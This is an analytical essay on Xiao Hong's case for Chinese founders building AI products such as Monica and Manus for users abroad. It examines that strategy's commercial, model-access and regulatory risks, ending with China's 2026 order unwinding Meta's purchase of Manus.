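# Xiao Hong's case for Chinese founders building AI products for global users

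## Xiao Hong's reasons for building for users outside China

Xiao Hong (肖弘), also known as Red Xiao, is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded Butterfly Effect (蝴蝶效应), the company that makes the browser assistant Monica and the AI agent Manus. He comes from Ji'an in Jiangxi province and studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, according to the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026).

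Xiao's first products served Chinese users of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. He began making WeChat tools as a student, and in 2015 he founded Nightingale Technology, which made Yiban Assistant (壹伴助手), a WeChat management tool. Weiban Assistant (微伴助手), for the business edition of WeChat, followed in 2019. After a rival, WeTool, closed in 2020, Weiban became the usual replacement. The Chinese company Minglue Technology eventually bought it. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a profile the English-language newsletter published soon after Manus came out, describes the sale as Xiao's first major financial success.

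He left Minglue in 2022 to build Monica, a browser extension that began as a "ChatGPT for Google". Users could open it on any web page to chat, translate or rewrite text. According to its listing on Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new software, Monica first launched there on 5 March 2023. Manus followed on 6 March 2025. It is an agent, which is software that works through all the steps of a task itself, such as researching a subject or building a website. Butterfly Effect made both products for users outside China.

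### What 出海 covers

The Chinese business term 出海 (chuhai), literally "going out to sea", at its plainest means a Chinese company or founder selling to customers outside China, but people also use it much more broadly. Peng Jiarong, founder of 美讯, told a forum in October 2026 that chuhai companies are in essence a new generation of Chinese multinationals (程程, 2026, *美讯创始人彭家荣：中国企业出海是新一代全球化的特征*). *AI推动出海进入责任重划阶段* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that companies often take the word to mean translating a website, buying advertisements and finding sales agents, when the real task is to rebuild the company as a global organization.

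Going global can mean three different things. A company can sell abroad while its staff, owners and legal home stay in China. It can move its headquarters and people to a place such as Singapore. Or its owners can sell it to a foreign buyer. Butterfly Effect went through all three. It sold Monica to foreign users and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta's purchase of the company followed in December 2025, and four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo it. In public, Xiao has argued for selling abroad but has said almost nothing about where a company should be based or who should own it.

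Most of that argument reaches English readers through ChinaTalk's translations. Only his remarks on large AI models come from an interview that ChinaTalk dates to January 2024. ChinaTalk gives no date for his sentence about choosing overseas consumers, which could come from any time between Monica's beginnings and March 2025. It says he "recently" argued for more globalization and attributes his comments on geopolitics to "a recent podcast", so both date from about the beginning of 2025. ChinaTalk also quotes a newly published three-hour podcast without naming its host. This is probably the long interview with Zhang Xiaojun that *Xiao Hong (Red)* (立委, 2025) summarized for Chinese software developers on 13 March 2025, though that summary doesn't mention overseas markets. The latest of Xiao's own statements is a post of 29 September 2026 on the Chinese social network Jike.

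### A larger market abroad and a harder one at home

Xiao's basic reason for choosing overseas consumers is that he "felt it was a larger, more commercially viable market", while "the domestic market seemed a bit more challenging". He presents both points as impressions and gives no figures to support them.

Market size alone is a weak reason for an AI company to build for users abroad. With older kinds of internet software, each extra user cost the maker less than the one before. Xu Yunlong, who runs a Beijing technology company, told a founders' round table in August 2026 that AI reverses this, because every new user adds computing costs. He said many AI companies with huge numbers of consumers hold little more than "valuation chips". *AI出海迎来怎样的转折和选择？* (2026), a report of the discussion by the Beijing news site 千龙网, does not connect this point with Xiao, but it applies directly to his argument.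 If users cost money, a bigger market only helps a company whose users pay, so Xiao's claim depends mostly on the words "commercially viable".

Manus's revenue partly supports Xiao's case. Its product for foreign users brought in annualized revenue of $400–500 million by the end of June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026). This shows that enough people abroad would pay for one good agent. It doesn't show that they pay better than Chinese users would have, since the company had no Chinese version of Manus for comparison. A large market also attracts large competitors. By October 2026, Manus faced a rival from OpenAI and Meta's agent Muse, which passed five million downloads within 22 days of its release.

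Xiao does not say why the Chinese market seemed harder in the passage that ChinaTalk translates. Past failure in China is an unlikely explanation, since he had built two WeChat tools and sold one to a Chinese buyer. But those tools helped people run accounts and businesses on WeChat, while Monica was for ordinary consumers, so his success in China was weaker evidence about the consumer market than it might seem.

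Other people have suggested two reasons, price and politics. Both are good reasons for a founder to hesitate about building for China, but nothing in the translated interviews shows that they were Xiao's. On price, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, build agents into products that people already use, as an extra service that supports the rest of the business. Manus charges for the agent alone, and 虎嗅网 expects free competitors to put pressure on its costs in China. On politics, Jing Yang argues in *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang*, an Analyse Asia podcast episode, that censorship and geopolitics force founders to choose between building for China and building for the world.

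China's poor funding market doesn't explain Xiao's turn abroad well. Jing Yang does report that HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China, had invested only a quarter of the $9 billion fund it raised in 2022, partly because investors had lost their usual ways of cashing out. But ZhenFund, a Chinese early-stage investor, backed Monica from the start, and Tencent and Sequoia China led the next round in 2023. Xiao also said in the January 2024 interview that investors "both domestic and international" had stopped paying for mere concepts in the second half of 2023, so the shortage gave him no reason to prefer one market over the other.

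Xiao's reasons for refusing ByteDance's offer are also uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance tried to buy Monica for $30 million in early 2024. ByteDance planned to fold the team and its technology into Doubao, its family of AI products, which ChinaTalk judges would have weakened Monica's separate position in the market. By the end of the year, Monica had raised money at a valuation of nearly $100 million. ChinaTalk quotes no explanation from Xiao, and he could just as well have thought the price was too low as wanted to stay independent of China's internet giants. He is least likely to have been firmly opposed to any sale, since he later agreed to sell to Meta.

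Xiao's later actions complicate the claim that China is the harder market but don't overturn it. In his Jike post of September 2026, he wrote that the company was "actively preparing" a version for China and hoped to work with others on it. 华侨网's *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026) reports that the company was assembling a separate team and working with Chinese model developers. That arrangement suggests a milder form of Jing Yang's rule, in which one company may be able to serve both markets, though probably not with one product. It is unclear whether it can succeed in both. The company had given no release date, and it would be entering the Chinese market late, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all had office agents on sale or in use there by then.

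### Founders who have never lived abroad

Xiao also addresses a doubt that many Chinese founders must have, which is whether they can build for global users without having lived abroad. He said that when he started the company "none of our founders had lived abroad for an extended period", and joked that everyone's English had peaked in high school and got worse at university. He admitted that if another founder who had lived in the United States had been standing next to him at the time, he would have picked that founder to work with.

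He had two replies to his own objection. The first was that founders should not measure themselves against each other in this way and should get on with their own work. The second was that the global market is so much bigger that "the market itself will provide the tuition fees for founders to learn". The idea is that a team that knows little about foreign users can release a product and spend part of the income on finding out what it got wrong, because in a big market even a clumsy first attempt can earn enough to pay for a second.

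There is some evidence that the team learned to sell abroad. Monica's website was eventually offered in Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and many other languages. The team's English had been weak, but within about two years it had learned to sell in English too. For the Manus launch, the company made a polished English video and gave early access to selected YouTubers and Twitter personalities. ChinaTalk compared the campaign to those of start-ups from Y Combinator, the American accelerator.

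Early sales did not fund all of Xiao's learning, though. He had already sold a company, and he had investors before Monica could have earned much. A first-time founder with neither would have to live on early sales and might run out of money before learning enough. Xiao's success also doesn't show how often the method works, because founders who learned nothing from the market, or learned too late, don't give three-hour interviews about it.

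How easy it is to sell abroad also depends on the product. A browser extension is among the easiest products to sell to strangers, because people can install it in a minute and remove it if they dislike it. The Huxiu essay describes a much harder sale, in which a foreign buyer wants to know whether the supplier exists, whether it holds the right certificates, and who is responsible if something goes wrong after payment. Xu Yunlong said at the August round table that even software needs payments and logins that meet global standards, and that overseas servers and a few translations do not make a company international. Founders in such businesses have to pay for this work before their first sale.

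Xiao's admission about the American-trained founder still holds. He accepts that experience abroad is useful, but claims that a large market can make up for the lack of it. His own company is a fair example of this, at least for a cheap consumer product with money already in the bank. A founder can quickly learn from the market what users will pay for, but may not learn of a government's objections until a single decision reveals them.

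### Why he wants Chinese founders to go further

In early 2025 Xiao turned his argument about what suits one company into advice for Chinese founders in general. "China's entrepreneurs of today should be more aggressive in globalizing", he said. He wanted them to enter foreign markets for the experience as well as the better market, and to compete with the whole world instead of staying in the places they already know.

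He supported this with a political argument, though he said he was no expert. He thinks countries are becoming more conservative and closed, but each wants the others to stay open. He concluded that "everyone hopes that their own entrepreneurs will think more globally", which by this reasoning means a Chinese founder who goes abroad is doing what China wants.

If every country wants to stay closed while its own companies expand abroad, as Xiao argues, then every country is also reluctant to host foreign companies. Xiao did not draw this conclusion, but his theory predicts that founders encouraged to leave home will meet suspicion and resistance in the markets he recommends.

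Xiao was right about how China would view sales abroad, since officials present business abroad as an achievement in their statistics. China's commerce ministry and two other departments counted $213.58 billion of direct investment abroad in 2025, up 11.1 percent in a year, and 58,000 Chinese-founded enterprises employing 4.76 million people in 189 countries and regions. 程程 relays the figures along with praise for these companies' contributions to their host countries. But all of these cases involve Chinese owners with assets abroad. When Meta bought Butterfly Effect, a foreign company was to own something that Chinese founders had made, and the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks forbade the purchase on 27 April 2026.

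Semafor's *What China’s biggest entrepreneurs don’t get*, a column written while Meta's lawyers were still working out how to undo the purchase, describes the grievance that Xiao "had switched sides" by selling to an American technology giant, and had taken with him intellectual property made with Chinese data, software and talent. The column places him in a line of Chinese entrepreneurs who misread the mood in Beijing, beginning with Jack Ma of Alibaba, whose financial company lost its stock market listing because he criticized banking regulators in 2020. If the column is right, Xiao worried about never having lived in America but misjudged his own government.

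Xiao advised founders to build for users abroad, but he never mentioned selling a company to foreigners, and China's decision blocked only the foreign ownership. China tolerated Butterfly Effect's foreign customers both before and after the order. At the end of September 2026, a few weeks after the company had resumed independent operation, it released Manus 2.0 for users overseas, as 凤凰网 reports, and in October it announced more than $500 million of new funding, with Tencent among the investors. However, Xiao's advice leaves out a risk for founders and their investors, who usually hope to sell their shares one day. If a company's users are all abroad, a foreign buyer is among the most natural candidates, and China may not allow the sale.

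### Geopolitics as an input

Xiao recognised that politics could get in the way. On the podcast in early 2025, he said that geopolitics, like many things, is beyond a founder's control and that "you can only treat it as an input". He related this to the Buddhist three poisons of greed, anger and ignorance, which the animated film *Ne Zha 2* had recently made popular. He had asked the chatbot DeepSeek to explain them, and liked its account of greed as attachment to favourable circumstances and anger as dissatisfaction with adverse ones. The lesson for founders is to do well what they can control and not get angry about the rest.

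This is sensible advice about temperament, but it is only half true as a description of the risk, because a founder decides how much of the input reaches the company. Xiao could not set American policy towards Chinese technology or Chinese policy towards foreign buyers, but he could choose where to put his headquarters, whose money to take, whose models to build on and what data to collect. Each of those choices gave some government or supplier leverage over him.

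In March 2025 ChinaTalk found the team working from Wuhan, though a reader commented under the article that the website's legal terms named a Singapore company as owner. The headquarters later moved to Singapore and the Chinese team shrank. By October 2026 the move had reversed, and all 17 advertised jobs were in Beijing. On 30 November Xiao registered a new, solely owned software company there with capital of just 1,000 yuan, according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026), a notice on the financial site Eastmoney. Xiao could change the company's address, but not where he and his colleagues came from or had done their early work, and Semafor's list of Chinese data, software and talent suggests that this history mattered more. While the Meta purchase was in dispute, Xiao was reportedly barred from leaving China. The ban had ended by the time of 联合早报's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026),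 a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language daily.

A founder with several offers can also choose investors. Butterfly Effect began with Chinese backers and later took money from Benchmark, an American venture firm. 虎嗅网 reports that Tencent took over Benchmark's shares during the buyback from Meta and became the largest outside institutional investor. The company thereby lost an American connection and became more closely tied to one of its main competitors in the Chinese market.

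User data is a less obvious risk for a company with Chinese founders and foreign users, and Xiao took it on willingly. He called the data that Monica gathers through its browser extension "critical" and counted it among the assets that would set the company apart. ChinaTalk notes that the extension asked for broad access to users' browser activity, including permission to log keystrokes. ChinaTalk also cites TikTok as proof that a strategy built on user data can work, but Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025.

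Xiao's earliest reason concerns the choice of model supplier and stems from the kind of company he decided to found. In the January 2024 interview he said he "wouldn't consider working on big models without sufficient business scale". He preferred to ask what applications he could build with other people's models. Poe, which let users choose among several companies' chatbots, was growing fast in the spring of 2023, and he told investors that perfecting such a "shell" around a model was still a big deal. According to 立委's summary of the Zhang Xiaojun interview, he went further and advised founders to predict what the next models will be able to do, build a product around that ability, and wait for it to arrive.

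The plan saves a lot of money, which is how a small team from Wuhan could release a leading agent. It also assumes that the supplier will still be willing to sell when the better model arrives. Monica started on OpenAI's technology, and Manus used Anthropic's Claude, which according to ChinaTalk would have made Manus illegal to operate in China. Butterfly Effect has turned to Chinese models for the Chinese version. Xiao can take the rules on either side as given, but with each product he decides which set of rules can cut off its access to models.

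## Payments and access to AI models

To sell an AI product abroad, a Chinese team has to collect money from users in many countries and get permission to use the best foreign models. Butterfly Effect struggled with payments while growing Monica, and largely solved the problem for Manus by using Stripe, an American payments company. Its access to models has always been less secure, because American developers care where a customer operates and, in Anthropic's case, who owns it.

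### Collecting money from foreign users

Monica drew more than 20 million users but at first struggled to earn revenue from them. Wang (2025) attributes much of this difficulty to distance in *AI Overseas Commercialization*, an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Most paying users lived in North America while the team worked in China, and support tickets often stayed open for days. The company was also too small to build its own payment system, so it relied on outside firms.

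A time difference of about half a day can hold up a support ticket for days. If each side is asleep when the other writes, every question and answer takes a day, and a disputed charge can easily require three or four messages.

The Manus team chose Stripe after learning that OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity used it. Stripe's checkout page accepted credit cards, Apple Pay, Google Pay, Alipay and Stripe's own wallet, Link. It showed prices in 31 local currencies, including the yen and the Saudi riyal, and handled exchange rates. As sales grew, criminals used Manus's checkout to test which stolen card numbers still worked, so Manus added Stripe's fraud filter, Radar. It also used Stripe Tax to handle tax rules in more than 200 countries and regions. According to Wang, payments were working worldwide within a month.

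Wang strongly favors Stripe and credits it with too much of Manus's growth. Zhang Tao, Manus's co-founder and chief product officer, told Wang that Stripe had saved the team "months of work", but he was praising a business partner in an article about that partner. A November 2025 Manus post about Stripe doesn't show how much Stripe contributed to that growth, because it describes a feature for people who build websites with Manus and want to charge their own customers.

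Demand was probably the larger cause. Stripe helped the company collect money from people who already wanted to pay. A week after the demonstration video spread, the waiting list had two million people, according to *Manus at $90M/year*, an estimate by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025) reports that some invitation codes sold second-hand for more than 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

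Payments are therefore a fairly small obstacle for founders who come after Xiao. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, needed only one engineer to install the same checkout. A founder still needs a company that can pass Stripe's identity checks, which Manus tells its users to complete before they accept real payments. Butterfly Effect already had a Singapore company, which probably helped.

### Prices and revenue

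Manus began charging in March 2025 with two plans, Starter at $39 a month and Pro at $199. By December it had switched to credit-based plans, in which each task uses credits according to the work involved. Free users received 1,000 credits once and 300 more each day. The Pro plan came in four sizes, and a Team plan, still on trial, cost $40 per seat per month. By October 2026 the Team plan started at $20 per seat for 4,000 credits, according to the company posts collected in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026).

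Every task costs Manus money, so a subscriber who keeps an agent busy all day can cost more than a flat fee brings in. Charging by credits makes heavy users pay more, but ordinary customers like a simple, predictable bill, and few can guess how many credits a report or a website will need.

At a Stripe event in Singapore on 20 August 2025, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist Ji Yichao announced that the company had annualized revenue of $90 million. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, but Ji did not explain his method (Deep News, *Manus Reveals Revenue Run Rate of $90 Million*, 2025).

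$90 million a year is $7.5 million a month. That would take about 192,000 subscribers if they all paid the $39 launch price, or roughly one for every ten people on the early waiting list. At $199 each, it would take fewer than 38,000. The actual number of subscribers is unknown because customers were on different plans.

In December 2025, Manus reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, or over $125 million including usage-based and other income. If Ji's August figure also covered all income, the total grew by an average of about 9 percent a month over those four months. Manus said growth had exceeded 20 percent a month since it released version 1.5 that autumn, so sales must have risen much more slowly before then. Excitement about the launch brought in a lot of money quickly, but the company needed a better product to keep growing.

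These figures support Xiao's view that the overseas market is commercially viable and his decision not to train a large model. TechNode compares Manus's $90 million with $70 million for the products of MiniMax, a Chinese company that trains its own models. The comparison covers only revenue, not what Manus paid other companies for its models. Sacra estimates that Japan, the Middle East and the United States brought in the most money, which suggests that Manus had spread well beyond Monica's North American base.

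### The models inside Monica and Manus

By the middle of 2023, Monica let users choose from every leading model because customers had asked for this, as Xiao explained in an interview translated by ChinaTalk. Manus chooses for them and uses different models for different parts of a task.

When Manus came out, users got it to reveal system files that pointed to Anthropic's Claude. Ji then confirmed on X that the product used Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that the team had trained further, as Fortune (2025) reported. Four months later, Zhang said in a stage interview published by Data Phoenix that Monica and Manus used only Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini. That can't always have been true of Monica, given Xiao's account of 2023. Manus may have stopped using Qwen by then, or Zhang may have been speaking loosely.

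Zhang also gave the best argument for Xiao's plan to build on other companies' models. He said that only one top model had been available three years earlier, but that by 2025 several laboratories sold very good ones at reasonable prices. An application company could pick the best model for each task and switch when a better one appeared, without spending three to six months on training. Zhang described Manus as a "hand" rather than another brain, and the team kept its structure simple and relied on the models for reasoning.

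The argument depends on the company being allowed to buy access to AI models. A wide choice of models keeps prices down and protects a customer if one supplier falls behind, but it protects the customer much less if the best suppliers all refuse to sell to it. Manus had a lot to lose from such a refusal, since by December 2025 it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

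### Why the same product could not open in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A company that uses generative AI to offer a service counts as a provider, even if another company trained the model. In practice, application companies therefore look for a model that Chinese regulators have already registered.

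Article 2 exempts companies that don't offer their service to the public in mainland China. This is a large advantage for an overseas-first product, because a team in Wuhan could develop Monica for foreign users without the registration it would have needed before offering Monica to the mainland public.

American developers' terms are a separate barrier that Chinese approval would not remove. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow its policy on supported regions, so a company can't buy Claude in Singapore and resell it inside an app in Shanghai.

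Zhang said these terms were why neither Monica nor Manus served users in China, and one reason for the move to Singapore. Xiao described going overseas as a choice between markets, but once he had decided to build on American models, he could not legally sell the same product in China. His advice therefore applies most strongly to founders who need American models, since those who can manage with Chinese ones have a real choice of market.

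### The planned version with Alibaba's Qwen

Manus tried to get around the problem in March 2025, shortly after the launch, by announcing a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team and planning a Chinese version built on Chinese models. Sacra's *Manus Qwen multimodal and cloud access* describes the benefits as favourable terms for computing power and access to models that handle text, images, audio and video.

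Nothing suggests that the Qwen version ever reached the public. In July Zhang said the company had aimed at the global market from its first day, and in August TechNode reported that Manus operated only overseas. It is unclear how the partnership ended or which side ended it. The retreat from China that summer is enough to explain why the product never appeared, but we can't infer from it whether the product worked well.

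Model quality would have mattered more for Manus than for many other products. A program with fixed steps can hide some of a model's weaknesses, but Manus deliberately has few fixed steps, so a weaker model makes the whole agent weaker. The new Chinese product also depends on the quality of its models, though they are newer. Wallstreetcn's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue* mentions Chinese developers as partners but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Alibaba is involved this time.

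### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could try to meet American developers' access rules by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route. It bars any organization whose owners control it from an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. This includes any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

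Anthropic's ownership rule applies even to customers who reach Claude through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Manus gets models through Bedrock, a service that sells access to several developers' models, according to Amazon Web Services' *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025), which does not name the models.

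The rule may well apply to Manus now that Meta no longer owns it. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the October 2026 funding round, and that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, but it gives no shareholdings. The round alone can't have created a Chinese majority, because $500 million buys only about an eighth of the company at the reported valuation of $4 billion. Whether the rule applies depends on what the investors already held and where each fund has its headquarters. The founders' shares also complicate the calculation, because the 50 percent test counts shares held by companies.

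Manus could still fall under the wider ban on control from China even if Chinese companies own less than half of it, because a large shareholder can have a strong say in how a company is run without holding a majority. A month before the round, China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the ownership as unsettled and mentioned talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

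Location is also a problem now that Manus is hiring in Beijing. An engineer there who used Claude to test the product would seem to break Anthropic's regional policy, no matter who owned the company. Given both rules, Manus would be unwise to rely on Claude long term, although there is no public sign that Anthropic has cut off its access.

A founder with acceptable shareholders could still lose access suddenly. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The interruption was short, but it shows a risk in Xiao's advice to design a product around the next model and wait for it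 to arrive.

### What Manus 2.0 runs on

Manus has not named the language models behind version 2.0, released on 28 September 2026. The launch post describes Cascade, the company's own software for organizing an agent's work, and in a later post Manus says only that it picks the best language model for each part of a task. In *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that Manus was using models from Anthropic and others in December 2025, but does not identify the current ones. The only model Manus names is Seedance 2.5, a video model made by ByteDance, so the overseas product already relies partly on a Chinese supplier.

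The day after the launch, the company introduced Manus Flex, which lets users connect their own account at a model provider. The provider bills them directly for the model, and Manus charges credits for its own services. Flex's first partners were OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, which give developers access to many different models.

Manus presents Flex as a way to give customers more choice. Flex could also help users keep access to a model if its developer refused to deal with Manus, because the user would hold the account. The developer might still object to a Chinese-owned company handling its model's output, and Flex does little for people who want Manus to choose the model for them.

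## Regulators in Beijing and Washington

Anthropic decides whether a customer is Chinese mainly by who owns it. A government can also consider where a company's users live, where it has its headquarters, its founders' citizenship and where its engineers developed the technology. In 2025 these tests conflicted for Butterfly Effect, which had foreign users, an American investor and a Singapore office, but also Chinese founders and a product written by engineers in China. Washington took an interest in the company about eight months before Beijing did.

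### Benchmark's investment and the US Treasury

In the spring of 2025, Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, and a Benchmark partner joined the company's board. Other American investors publicly objected, and Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that the deal "makes zero sense". The US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether new rules on American investment abroad covered the deal and, if not, why not, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

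The legal basis was the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), which carries out an August 2023 executive order and took effect in January 2025. The rule requires Americans to report some investments in foreign AI companies and bans others. It applies to companies that have a link to a "country of concern", which at that time meant China, and do certain kinds of work listed in the rule.

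A company has that link if its legal home, headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens and companies hold at least half of it. A company based elsewhere can also qualify if a Chinese business in which it holds a stake accounts for more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or running costs.

Benchmark's lawyers had advised that Butterfly Effect was not technically Chinese. Its parent was a Cayman Islands company, its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China. The Cayman registration is the weakest part of this argument, because under the rule a parent's status also depends on the business it owns. Much of the team was still in China that spring, so Chinese salaries may have been a large share of the running costs. But Manus also paid for foreign models and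 servers, and the company's accounts are not public.

The lawyers' stronger argument was that Manus was a "wrapper" around other companies' models and did not advance AI in China because it trained none of its own. The rule's definition of an AI system includes any application that runs even partly on a model, so Manus was not exempt just for being an application. The lawyers had to show that building such an application was not one of the listed activities. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had made this harder by writing on X that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and the team had fine-tuned some of the models it used.

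The best legal defence for Xiao's American investor was that he built on other companies' models. His focus on global users was no defence, because the rule applies regardless of where a company's customers live.

It is unclear how the inquiry ended. The Treasury judges investors by what they knew at the time of the deal, or could have learned by then through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Advice from several law firms would have helped Benchmark show that it had been diligent, but would not have established that the advice was correct.

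### The move to Singapore

Butterfly Effect founded its Beijing company in April 2022 and its Singapore company in about 2023, well before it moved. Engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by a Chinese disputes lawyer in an article on the case for the legal directory Chambers and Partners.

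联合早报 reports that the headquarters moved to Singapore and the team left China in July 2025. Accounts differ on what happened to the Chinese staff. The Chambers and Partners article cites media reports that most moved to Singapore. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes a smaller domestic workforce and founders who shut down their Chinese operations. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

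The Treasury's inquiry may have encouraged the move, which came about two months later, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Zhang Tao, the co-founder, cited access to American models as one reason for it. Moving could not have changed Benchmark's legal position much, because the rule depends on the facts on the day of the investment. But it would have made the company easier for the next American investor or buyer to deal with.

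China took no public action against the move at the time, though it might have had grounds to. If the Beijing company transferred money, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore one, the transfer could have required approval or filing under China's outbound investment rules. No Chinese authority has publicly said that such a transfer took place.

### Meta's purchase and China's review

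On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. Most reports put the price at about $2 billion, and Axios estimated $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the American law firm O'Melveny, the purchase closed that month, and Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations by the time China ruled on it.

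Closing so quickly was risky. China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021, require a foreign buyer to file before taking control of a Chinese business in key technologies or important internet services. Neither Meta nor Manus is publicly known to have filed. They may have assumed the rules did not apply when an American company bought a Singaporean one. In March, Meta said the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome (Quartz, 2026).

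China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border mergers. The ministry did not say that anyone had broken these laws, but the list showed how many kinds of connection to China the government was considering.

Many lawyers expected the government to use export controls, which seemed the natural tool, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (CFIUS is the American committee that reviews foreign investment). China's list of restricted technologies covers some AI interfaces, but the Chambers and Partners article says the entry applies only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities. Manus was a product for foreigners, so the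 entry would have been an awkward fit. This is one of the few ways Xiao's choice of market may have helped him legally.

The data rules also fit the deal poorly. Zhou thinks it probably raised serious concerns because Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of user, operational and training data connected to China. But Benchmark's lawyers had said that all of Manus's data was abroad, and the company had no Chinese version of the product that could collect more data in China. Some of the data Zhou describes may date from the product's early development there, but that is a guess.

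In March the authorities called Xiao and Ji to Beijing for meetings, and afterwards they could not leave China. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that they were prohibited from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised them to stay but had not issued a formal exit ban. China's foreign ministry said on 26 March that it was unaware of any ban, and the commerce ministry gave a similar answer on 2 April. No authority has published an order or named a law behind the restriction. The restriction gave Beijing direct leverage over the two founders while their company was based in Singapore. Former Manus employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office without them.

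### The order of 27 April 2026

The order came from the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. In Geopolitechs' translation, the one-sentence notice states that the office "has decided to block the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and requires the parties to unwind the deal. The notice does not name Meta or Butterfly Effect, give a reason, or cite a specific article of law. A version by Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, names Meta.

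*The Manus Decision* (2026), a briefing by another American law firm, Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal. Because the notice is short, lawyers have had to work out its legal basis from the Measures.

Article 2 covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", including purchases of a Chinese company's shares or assets. Article 4 applies when the foreign buyer gains control, which can mean owning more than half the shares or having strong influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology. Article 9 requires the office to forbid an investment that harms national security, unless conditions can remove the harm. If the deal has already closed, Article 12 requires the parties to sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

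Most of these steps are easy to apply to Manus, because Meta plainly gained control and an AI agent plausibly counts as key technology. Article 2 is harder to apply, because Meta bought a company outside China and it is not obvious that it invested inside China. The lawyer writing for Chambers and Partners suggests that the word "indirectly", together with the notice's word "project", brings the purchase under Article 2. On this reading, the office was reviewing one continuous project that began in China and later moved, and the Singapore company was only its latest legal form. This is plausible, but the same lawyer accepts that the decision does not identify which people, companies or technology made up the project.

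The parties could not test this reading in court, because Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Before a decision, the Measures let companies consult the office ahead of filing, explain why a deal is safe, change it during the review or accept conditions. According to the Chambers and Partners article, the ban probably followed a failed negotiation of this kind. The founders' meetings in Beijing fit that account, though nobody has disclosed what the two sides discussed.

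### What tied Manus to China

As of April 2026, Manus was not a Chinese company by most of the usual tests. It served users abroad, had its headquarters in Singapore, and belonged to Meta, an American company. According to a headline in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Singapore's government said in July that the affair had broken no local law and that the government respected other countries' security concerns.

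The remaining connections to China are the founders' citizenship and the place where they developed the technology. The Measures do not mention founders' citizenship, and a test based on it would be very broad, covering any company a Chinese citizen founded anywhere. Citizenship probably mattered more to enforcement, because it is easier to keep a founder in China if he has family and colleagues there and a Chinese passport. The stronger legal connection is that people in China built the first version of Manus. Zhou also gives most weight to a company's technology, engineers, data and commercial roots in China, and concludes that moving to Singapore does not help a company that keeps these ties.

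If that is right, a founder who writes the first version of a product in Singapore has a much better claim to be outside China's reach than one who writes it in Beijing and moves after it succeeds. It is still unclear how much early work in China would put a company within that reach. The Chambers and Partners article treats this uncertainty as the drawback of a test that is hard to evade, and founders would bear most of the risk.

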